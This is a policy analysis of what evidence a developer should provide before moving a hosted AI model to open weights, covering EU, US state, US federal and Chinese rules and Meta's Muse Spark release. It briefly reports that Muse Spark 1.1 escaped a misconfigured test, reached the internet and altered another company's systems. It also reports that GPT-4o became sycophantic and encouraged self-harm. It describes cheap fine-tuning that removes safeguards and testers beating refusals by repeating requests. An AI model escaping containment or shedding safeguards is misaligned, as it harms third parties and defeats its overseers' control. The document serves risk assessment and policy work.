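# Evidence standards for moving an AI model from API access to open weights

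## What changes when a hosted model's weights are published

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. Anyone with the weights file and computers powerful enough to run it has a working model. A developer can keep the file on its own servers or a partner's and let people use the model only through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its reply. It can also publish the file so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, which then has "open weights". Some developers first offer only hosted access (the hosted stage) and publish the weights later. The evidence that the law should require from a developer before publication depends on what publication changes.

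"Open weights" is a narrower term than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often call a release open when they have shared the weights but withheld the training data and code. Without the data and code, nobody can rebuild the model from scratch, but anyone can still run and repurpose it, so the weights are what matter for misuse.

### Fine-tuning and the two kinds of safeguard

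Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. A company might fine-tune a general model on its own support tickets, or a university on texts in a language the developer neglected. The same procedure can add a harmful ability or weaken the model's safeguards.

Developers build some safeguards against misuse into the model by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. The provider applies others outside the model, on its servers, by using classifiers to scan prompts and outputs for signs of misuse, checking customers' identities, and banning accounts that break the rules.

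Once a model's weights are published, its developer can no longer enforce safeguards that run outside the model. The developer can release a content filter with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone running the model can trivially disable it. Safeguards trained into the model are published with it, but fine-tuning can remove them. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that researchers have used fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples to undo even techniques meant to resist such tampering. Casper and colleagues add that an attack of several thousand training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Fine-tuning on benign data can also cause harm by accident, because it sometimes erodes a model's refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk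 Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this risk separately from misuse.

Sometimes an attacker need not fine-tune at all. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, and the model occasionally refused. The testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

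Filtering the training data is a more durable defence, because fine-tuning does not easily supply knowledge the model never had. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes joint research in which filtering was more than ten times as effective against adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training. However, a filtered model can still use hazardous text that someone puts in the prompt.

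### What a provider can do in the hosted stage

While a model runs only on its provider's servers, every prompt passes through them, so the provider can log prompts, outputs, account data and classifier flags. These records are called telemetry. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, required 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model so that it could study jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A provider can also block prompts or replies, ban accounts and limit how many requests an account sends.

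A developer that hosts its own model can patch it. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and the company restored the previous version.

A company that hosts a model can also withdraw it altogether. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). By 1 July, it had restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The company said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

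A provider's control over a hosted model is imperfect, and publishing the weights leaves it with almost none. Anthropic wrote that it suspects no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API without holding the weights, and Tse and colleagues note that this too can override the model's guardrails. They add that providers have only a narrow view of what customers do with a model.

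Once someone has downloaded the weights, the provider can no longer log or filter that copy's use, ban its users, patch it or withdraw it. The provider can keep every safeguard on its own API, but a person bent on misuse has no reason to use the API. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but users may ignore it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, which the licence explicitly prohibited. Publication may even weaken models that stay closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the possibility that attackers can study an open model to find flaws that similar closed models share.

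### Why nobody can undo publication

Every download is a complete model, and its holder can copy it again. The Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and the model's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, lists 410,074 downloads in a month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 versions in compressed number formats. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has passed three million downloads a month, by Casper and colleagues' count. If OpenAI found in that model the kind of fault it found in GPT-4o, it could publish a corrected version but could not make people switch to it. Taking the file down slows further spread, as UK AISI advises, but does not remove copies on private machines. Many of those machines will be in other countries, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international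 problem.

A large model's size is some obstacle to misuse. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and a German news report, KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), puts the minimum for running it at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can handle. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. They also describe how this obstacle shrinks once a single professional team strips the safeguards and re-releases the model, because people without that skill can then download it.

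A developer that keeps a model hosted can still publish its weights later, but publication cannot be undone. A mistaken delay forgoes the benefits of openness only while it lasts, whereas the harm from a mistaken publication continues for as long as someone finds the model useful.

### What publication brings

The benefits are substantial, and they come from the same fact as the risks, namely that the user holds the file.

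Publishing the weights gives researchers the most direct access to a model. An API returns outputs, but some research on how a model works internally requires its parameters. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

Published weights let organisations keep sensitive data private. A hospital, for example, can run a model on its own machines without sending patients' details to an outside company. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, lists this among the main advantages but warns that the organisation then becomes responsible for monitoring, access control and safeguards against harmful content.

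Local control also matters because a provider cannot change or retire a copy it does not hold. Anthropic's customers lacked that assurance in June 2026. A hosted model's safeguards can also obstruct defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to investigate a security breach after American frontier models declined to help.

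The effect on competition is harder to measure. In UK AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, which may reflect business strategy as much as openness. Evidence of wider economic gains is limited. Özcan and colleagues found few studies specific to open-weight models and reasoned from research on open science and open-source software instead. Tse and colleagues nonetheless accept that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk.

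### The tiers between closed and open

Developers can also choose an intermediate level of access, or release tier. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six tiers: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Later proposals add more intermediate tiers, including downloads for credentialed researchers only, modelled on biomedical archives such as UK Biobank.

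| Release tier | What outsiders can do | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Everything |
| Vetted testers | Use the model under agreed conditions | All use, by a few known people |
| Public app or API | Send prompts and receive outputs | All use on its servers |
| API with fine-tuning | Train a variant that stays on the provider's servers | All use, and the training data that customers submit |
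| Download for approved users | Hold, run and alter the weights | Who receives the file first |
| Open weights | Download, run, alter and pass on the weights | Its own hosted service and future versions |
| Fully open | The same, with training data and code as well | Its own hosted service and future versions |

A provider can reverse any level of access up to and including an API with fine-tuning. Once someone downloads the weights, the provider has to rely on the recipients' good behaviour. Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable as a technical barrier because researchers share files within their circles, though gating still adds some friction. Engineers have proposed giving users only part of a model, or an encrypted one, to make the loss of control less abrupt. These methods are a long way from practical use. Casper and colleagues report that encrypted computation works for models with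 tens of millions of parameters, which are some ten thousand times smaller than GLM-5.3.

### Two meanings of "staged release"

"Staged release" first meant publishing smaller versions of a model before larger ones, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Now it usually means widening access to one model, tier by tier. The US government asked OpenAI to limit the initial rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

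If a developer publishes a small version first, outsiders can fine-tune it and learn how modification affects it, but the larger version may be more capable. If the developer instead widens hosted access, people can use the full model, but only with its filters on and without access to its weights.

GLM-5.3 had a staged release in the newer sense. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners tried it first in controlled settings, then Z.ai offered broader access and an API, and it published the weights on 28 August. Tse and colleagues present the release as a practical example of matching the release channel to the risk, but Z.ai co-wrote their framework, so their account is partly a developer's description of its own conduct. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged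 it would have no control over how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

A plan to host a model for a time before publishing its weights also depends on keeping the weights secure. Stability AI had such a plan for its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage.

Z.ai chose its own waiting period and tests. Cooley notes that many legal frameworks do not yet distinguish open-weight models from proprietary ones. Lawmakers could require a developer to provide one or more of three kinds of evidence before it moves a model from API access to open weights. The first is a clean record, meaning a period of hosted use in which the provider's monitoring has found no serious misuse. The second is evaluations of what the model can do, including after testers fine-tune it toward harm. The third is elapsed time, a minimum wait between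 the hosted launch and publication so that defenders can prepare and unforeseen problems can surface.

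## What laws and developers ask for today

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 attach their main duties to a model's first release. Neither sets a separate test for a developer that already offers a model through an API and now wants to publish the weights. China's proposed export controls treat API access and the release of weights differently, but they require almost no evidence about safety. Developers therefore decide largely for themselves what safety evidence to show, as Meta did when it published a version of its Muse Spark model in October 2026.

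| Regime | What a developer must show | To whom, and when | What changes when a hosted model's weights come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Evaluations, risk assessment and safeguards, for the most capable models | The EU's AI Office, by the time the model first reaches the market | No separate approval; signatories of the code must update an assessment that no longer holds |
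| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | The public, before or at deployment | A new report only if the developer has substantially modified the model |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety framework and reports of serious incidents | The public and the state | No separate test |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Compliance, through a yearly independent audit from 2028 | An outside auditor | Audits follow the calendar |
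| US federal review | What the developer agrees to submit | The federal government, before release | The programme reportedly leaves open-weight models out |
| China, proposed export controls | Who receives which technology, where and for what use | The commerce ministry, before export | API access is outside the controls; publication is inside them, with an automatic licence |

### The EU AI Act

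The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties.

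The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that frontier releases fall into this class. The exemption therefore mostly helps developers of smaller models, whose weights are less likely to enable serious harm.

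For a model with systemic risk, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The same duties apply to hosted and open models. They are triggered by "placing on the market", which means first making the model available in the EU, and the Act's recitals list an API as one way to do this. A developer that offers a model through an API in the EU has therefore already placed it on the market, and no article requires a new filing if the developer later publishes the weights. The duty to assess and reduce risk continues throughout, so the developer must consider how publication changes the risks, but it need not show anyone its reasoning beforehand.

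A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further in its chapter on safety and security. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, a Model Report containing their evaluations and their reasons for judging the risks acceptable. They commit to making a model available only if its risks are acceptable. Their safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning to a degree that suits how they distribute the model. If they deliberately change a model in a way that invalidates their earlier reasoning, they must complete a new assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

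Publishing the weights looks like such a change whenever the earlier reasoning relied on account bans or output filters. But the signatory judges whether it has reasonable grounds to think its reasoning has failed, and the code does not list publishing the weights as automatic grounds. A signatory could therefore argue that publication is not such a change because the model file is the same as before.

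The code also has a lighter track for "similarly safe or safer" models. If a new model qualifies by comparison with a reference model that has already been through the full process, the signatory can skip some work, including independent outside evaluation. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no known difference in capabilities, safeguards or "affordances" (roughly, what the model's surroundings allow it to do) that would foreseeably raise the risk. An open version of a hosted model can easily meet the benchmark condition because it is the same model or a slightly weaker one, but it should usually fail the safeguards condition because it lacks the provider's filters and bans. If regulators let a developer rely on benchmark scores alone, the developer could skip outside evaluation when it matters most.

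After release, signatories must keep watching for signs that the risks have become unacceptable. The code suggests methods such as privacy-preserving logs, user feedback, bug bounties, and searches of software repositories, known malware and public forums. Only the logs require the developer to host the model, so the developer of an open model can still search forums and malware collections, though these searches find only publicly visible misuse. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, and publishing the weights is one accepted way to do this.

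The law places few duties on people who modify a published model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The fine-tuning attacks that Casper and colleagues estimated to cost tens of dollars use far less, so the original developer's assessment may be the only one. In August 2026 the Commission gained enforcement powers, including the power to order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order is much more effective when the model is available only through an API than when thousands of people have already copied its weights.

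### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. By the time it deploys a new model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them, but the report doesn't need anyone's approval.

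The law's definition of deployment covers both API access and open weights, because it includes making a model available for use and making it available for modification or copying. But the duty to report applies to "a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version". A developer that publishes the same weights it has been hosting therefore seems to owe no second report. A developer that first gives the model extra safety training might owe one, and the law does not define "substantially modified".

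California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks and prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require a framework to set conditions for publishing weights, but if a framework does set them, California can enforce them.

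Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer can detect incidents involving a hosted model through its telemetry, but if the weights are open, it will probably hear of an incident from the victims or the press, if at all.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The bill the state legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whether through an API or by releasing its weights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition of amendments that removed this ban. Of the American measures discussed here, the ban came closest to requiring developers to have a defensible view of the risk before releasing a model.

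Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit could catch a developer that ignored its own framework when it published a model, but the weights might have been public for months by then.

### The federal review programme

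An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary federal review of advanced models before release. The review apparently does not cover open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), an opinion article by Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. He also calls the programme secretive and says little is known about it. The word "apparently" is MacCarthy's. He describes the programme as he understood it in August and does not quote the order to support the claim.

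MacCarthy thinks the programme is voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention. If he is right, developers of closed models would face real pressure to submit to review, and the programme would give them an odd incentive to avoid it by publishing the weights, which they cannot take back.

Defenders of the exclusion can say that reviewing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards that the reviewers tested. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs. This only partly answers the objection, because a closed model's provider can still close the account of a customer it catches doing this. The objection holds for a review that only checks whether a model refuses bad requests, but not for one that measures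 what the model can do without its refusals. The second kind of review would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one.

MacCarthy also wants the government to be able to ban open models that fail review. He accepts that files would still circulate, but argues that most people get them from Hugging Face or run them on the servers of large cloud companies, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would probably keep a model away from ordinary businesses and casual users, but it would do less to stop a well-resourced group abroad. It works best if the review comes before the first download.

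### China's export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The ministries took comments until 15 November and in the meantime required exports of the listed technologies to be registered. That requirement took effect at once and covered transfers already under way.

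In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a question-and-answer text from the state broadcaster, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said the controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Serving foreign customers through an API, an app or a website keeps the technology in China, so the controls do not apply. The spokesperson also excluded lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, but said that installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported the same distinction between overseas deployment and API access.

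The numerical thresholds are in an annex to the notice, and press accounts give them unevenly. 财新's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from a Chinese business news outlet, leads with a single figure, two trillion parameters. A magazine article, 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists three conditions and adds that any one of them is enough:

- training that used at least 10^26 operations
- at least two trillion parameters
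- capability among the top ten in the world

The difference matters for a model like GLM-5.3. Its 753 billion parameters are far below the limit, but a high enough ranking would have brought it under the controls if Z.ai had not already published it. A ranking is also an awkward legal test because a competitor's release can move a model into or out of the top ten.

Some conditions do not depend on size. The proposal would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". It would also prohibit exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. The spokesperson said the rule on malicious code was needed because non-state actors or malicious groups might obtain the technology. Open weights raise a similar concern,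 but the controls cover the technology a company exports and do not test what a published model lets people do.

According to 央视新闻, a company that open-sources a restricted AI technology would receive an automatic licence and could in practice export as soon as it filed. The export controls would not cover technology already made public through open-sourcing or academic papers.

Under these rules, Baidu could sell API access abroad without a licence for ERNIE 5.0, a closed model that, according to 荣, has more than two trillion parameters. It would need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's servers. It would also need one to publish the weights, but would get it automatically, and the controls would then stop applying to the model. The rules would therefore restrict publication, the least reversible of these transfers, less than installation for one known customer.

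That order makes sense if the purpose is to keep valuable technology under Chinese ownership while supporting open-source development, but it would be backwards as a control on misuse. 荣 traces the measure partly to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The Chinese authorities blocked the deal in April 2026.

The registration form from China's Ministry of Commerce requires little information about safety. It covers the identities of the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. It does not require an evaluation, a record of misuse of the hosted model, or a waiting period. The form is also poorly suited to public downloads, because a developer that posts a file on Hugging Face cannot name the recipient or the destination country.

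The notice does not clearly require registration for publishing weights during the interim period. It lists transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes of control, and an open licence that foreigners can accept arguably counts as a licence for use abroad. At least two companies seem to have interpreted it that way. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed open-source releases and overseas licensing.

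*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) gave the same sentence a stronger meaning in English. It translated the sentence as saying that the companies had "obtained" open-source and overseas licensing rights, which suggests that an official examined and approved the models. The Chinese wording mentions registration and completed releases, but not a grant of rights. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, so the post remains the only evidence for the episode, and it does not show that anyone reviewed the models' safety.

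### A proposal to make openness depend on evidence

None of these governments has adopted the tiered system that Özcan and colleagues proposed in a 2025 report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They found no commonly accepted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly. They want a model's degree of openness to depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, regardless of the developer's commercial interests or beliefs about openness.

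Tiered release would reverse the present default. Today a developer in Europe or California that has met the duties of first release may publish a model's weights unless its own assessment rules that out. Under tiered release, each wider tier would need its own justification, and a model could stay on an API because nobody had yet shown that its weights were safe to publish. Evidence would have to come before publication, which cannot be reversed. But the developer of a harmless model, and the hospitals and researchers who need its weights, might wait a long time for proof that is hard to produce. How serious a problem this is depends on how much proof is required and who has to supply it.

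### Meta's Muse Spark, from closed model to open weights

Meta published the weights of its earlier Llama models but kept those of Muse Spark closed when it launched the model in April 2026. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already written in July 2025 that the company would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

Meta released a new version of its rules for severe risks, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, with the launch. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the framework as covering chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. The same standards apply whether Meta releases a model openly, through an API or only in its own products. Meta promised to test models before and after adding safeguards, and to publish its results, the reasons for each decision and the limitations it was still working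 on. It also monitored live traffic because, it said, no evaluation is exhaustive.

On 9 July, Meta opened an API for Muse Spark 1.1. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) mainly found that, without safeguards, the model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological risks, and that Meta could not rule this out for cyberattacks. The threshold is a capability that could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, so the finding complicates any plan to publish the weights. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, version 1.1 solved 92.9% on the first attempt, compared with 65.4% for the April version. It was much weaker on harder tests such as ExploitGym, where it scored 0.8%, compared with 14.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

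Meta released the model because safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". These included refusals and mechanisms to deter persistent malicious users and look for suspicious patterns in a user's activity over long periods. Meta described the safeguards as tailored to the API. It treated the API as a conservative upper limit on the added risk across its products, since outside developers could do more with the model there than in Meta's own apps. That is a sensible way to choose what to test for a hosted model. Open weights give users more freedom than the API does, so the limit does not apply to an open-weight release.

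The July report does contain some evidence useful for deciding whether to release weights. Meta tested a "helpful-only" variant, which had never undergone refusal training, to see what the model could do when it did not refuse. An attacker who fine-tunes the refusals out of an open model is trying to produce something similar. Testing this variant gives a better idea of an open model's dangers than the API's refusal rates do, but it does not show what an attacker could add by training the model on new, harmful material.

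On 5 August, nearly four weeks after the API opened, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had got out of a cybersecurity test. MacCarthy recounts that Irregular, the outside firm running the test, had misconfigured it, and the model reached the internet and altered another company's internal systems. By the middle of the month, Meta had also said it would publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced the plan when the company released Muse Glimmer, a small open model. In September, Meta released version 1.3 as a hosted model. Constantin reported that Meta still intended to open 1.2 but had not decided whether to open 1.3.

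Meta released the weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, 98 days after launching the API for version 1.1. The model has 816 billion parameters, and Meta advertised that it would run on two Apple desktop computers, so the hardware needed to misuse a model of this size privately now costs as much as two high-end desktops.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) discusses safety briefly. It acknowledges that open weights raise considerations of their own and says Meta gave the model additional safety training for that reason. It reports strong safeguards in the risk categories Meta measured and states that the model met the thresholds Meta's framework requires for release. It refers readers to the model card on Hugging Face for detailed results and says a full evaluation report will be "available soon". Meta had released the July API with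 its full report, but it released the open weights before theirs, even though it cannot reverse an open-weight release.

The published model differed from the one people had been using. According to the model card, which Lambert quotes, it received extra training to make it more robust against misuse when it runs without external guardrails. Some observers suspected that this training had damaged the model, because it scored below the newer version 1.3. Lambert thinks it much more likely that Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 with its safety behaviour adjusted, which would mean a loss of only one point on a general index of capability. The name, the timing and Wang's earlier announcement support his view, but he is inferring the model's origin.

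Extra training before release is a reasonable response to the loss of filters and bans, and a developer that skipped it would deserve criticism. But the record from months of hosted use then comes from a slightly different model, which ran behind safeguards that the published model lacks. If the extra training strengthened refusals, the hosted record might overstate how often the open model complies with a harmful request. The record is weaker evidence of how the open model behaves after someone has fine-tuned it.

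Version 1.1 without safeguards was at "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, and a one-point drop on a general index is no reason to think that version 1.2 had lost the relevant knowledge after its safety training. Muse Spark Open could still have met the framework's requirements if the new training removed dangerous abilities or made refusals very hard to undo. Meta might instead have counted refusals as a fully effective safeguard even though users can train them away, in which case the result would mean much less. Meta did not say in its announcement which of these happened and described no test in which anyone fine-tuned the model toward harm, so an outsider who read the announcement on 15 October had to take the company's conclusion on trust.

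The model card also recommends deploying Muse Spark Open inside a larger system with guardrails suited to its purpose. Companies that host the model for customers may well do so, and several offered the model on the first day. Meta's licence includes an acceptable use policy and requires a separate agreement from companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue that build the model into their products. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

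In Europe, those terms would probably disqualify Muse Spark Open from the AI Act's open-source exemption even if it carried no systemic risk, because the Commission's guidelines do not treat a licence as free and open-source if it restricts use or makes large companies negotiate separately. Meta declined to sign the code of practice in July 2025, so the code did not commit it to finishing a new assessment before a changed model reaches the market. California's SB 53 may have required Meta to publish a new report on the day of release, if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train and the extra safety training counts as a substantial modification. A model card with detailed results might satisfy that duty. The law requires only summaries of the risk assessments, and a developer can supply those without showing how the model behaves once somebody has removed its refusals.

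## What claim the evidence has to support

Meta's statement that Muse Spark Open met its thresholds for release could mean that the model refuses harmful requests, that nobody could train it into something dangerous, or that it gives attackers little they did not already have. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. "The model is safe" is too vague for a developer to prove or a regulator to refute, so a law that makes publication depend on evidence has to specify which claim the evidence must support.

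### Four claims about safety

Heron is a hypothetical text model whose developer has hosted it for a year and wants to publish the weights. In standard tests, Heron refuses 99 of every 100 harmful requests. But after testers fine-tune it on virology papers, it helps with dangerous laboratory work about as well as a specialist would. Another developer's open-weight model, which thousands of people have downloaded, does equally well after the same training. Hospitals in several countries want to run Heron on their own machines because it handles their languages better than any open model.

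| Claim | What the developer must show | Heron's result |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour | The model as shipped refuses harmful requests and rarely makes dangerous mistakes | Pass |
| No dangerous ability | The model lacks the ability even after foreseeable modification | Fail |
| Little added risk | Publication gives attackers little beyond what they can already get | Pass, for biology |
| Net benefit | The added benefits outweigh the added harm | Probably a pass |

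Heron's good behaviour matters to the hospitals, which will run it as shipped, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who can fine-tune the refusals away. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary tests, in which evaluators send prompts and read the replies, give only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave.

Heron's developer must say which modifications it has considered to show that the model has no dangerous ability. Tse and colleagues recommend judging open weights by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, where the actor has expertise, data and computing power comparable to a developer's. But such an actor might be able to train a dangerous model from scratch, so the claim needs a stated limit, such as a budget for computing power and specialist data. The limit should reflect the most capable people likely to modify the model, because everyone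 else can download what they produce.

A model with no dangerous ability also adds little risk, at least of the kinds its developer tested for, but a model that adds little risk can still have dangerous abilities. Heron adds little biological risk only because the other open model exists. Without that model, Heron would fail on added risk even with the same weights, and the case for net benefit would depend on weighing better hospital software against a small chance of an epidemic.

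Suppose an assessor, before seeing any evidence, estimates a 10% chance that publishing Heron's weights would enable serious misuse. That estimate should cover only misuse that would not have happened without publication, so it should exclude any attack that someone would otherwise have carried out with the other open model.

### Measuring the added risk

Researchers call the risk that publication adds "marginal risk". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They propose assessing it in six steps:

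1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how much of this harm already occurs without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law, and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm or defeat those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences, perhaps using the same models.
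6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. A study of personalised scam emails did not examine whether open models could help scammers get past the protections in email services and operating systems. One on biological weapons made no comparison with what an attacker could find on the internet. A study of disinformation showed that language models make content cheaper but left out the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably larger. They stress that these gaps make the studies insufficient to show that open models add risk, but don't make them wrong.

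The complete study concerned computer-generated child sexual abuse material. As a baseline, its researchers found that less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they analysed was photorealistic and computer-generated. They also traced most of the computer-generated material to the openly available Stable Diffusion models and examined why defences such as watermarks fell short.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the marginal risk in two cases themselves. They judged it considerable for sexual images of people who have not consented, because users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share it with people who have no technical skill. They judged it low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and nobody had shown that malicious users had succeeded with open ones.

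The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024, long before Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights over this ability. A developer should have to check that an old finding of low marginal risk still holds for the new model before relying on it, even for the same kind of misuse.

The framework permits baselines other than the current state of the world. For a model already on an API, the most direct comparison is between publishing its weights and continuing to host it. The assessor then has to examine the API's safeguards, because an attacker who can already jailbreak the hosted model gains less from the weights.

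OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 shows how much the comparison matters. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed comparably. This is better evidence than the closed model's score that publication added little risk, because OpenAI could monitor and block users of the closed model. But the best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The results therefore support a claim of little added risk much better than a claim of no dangerous ability, although OpenAI reported that even versions it had fine-tuned toward harm stayed below its "high" capability threshold.

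### Counting the benefits against the same baseline

Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not a complete basis for release decisions, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or consider what society loses if a model stays closed. It also leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

The US government has come close to adopting net benefit as its test. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence on marginal risk did not justify either restricting open weights then or permanently ruling out restrictions. It recommended considering intervention when the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, favours openness more strongly, arguing that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict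 them only on confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It found little evidence in August 2025 that open models were materially increasing catastrophic risk, partly because banks, security firms and suppliers of biological materials can also stop attacks.

That argument is strong against a ban that rests on speculation alone. But the benefits also need a baseline. If Heron adds little risk because an equivalent open model exists, many users could get the same benefits from that model. The developer can fairly count better service for hospitals whose languages the other model handles badly, but not the whole value of private, local AI, since the hospitals could already have some of that.

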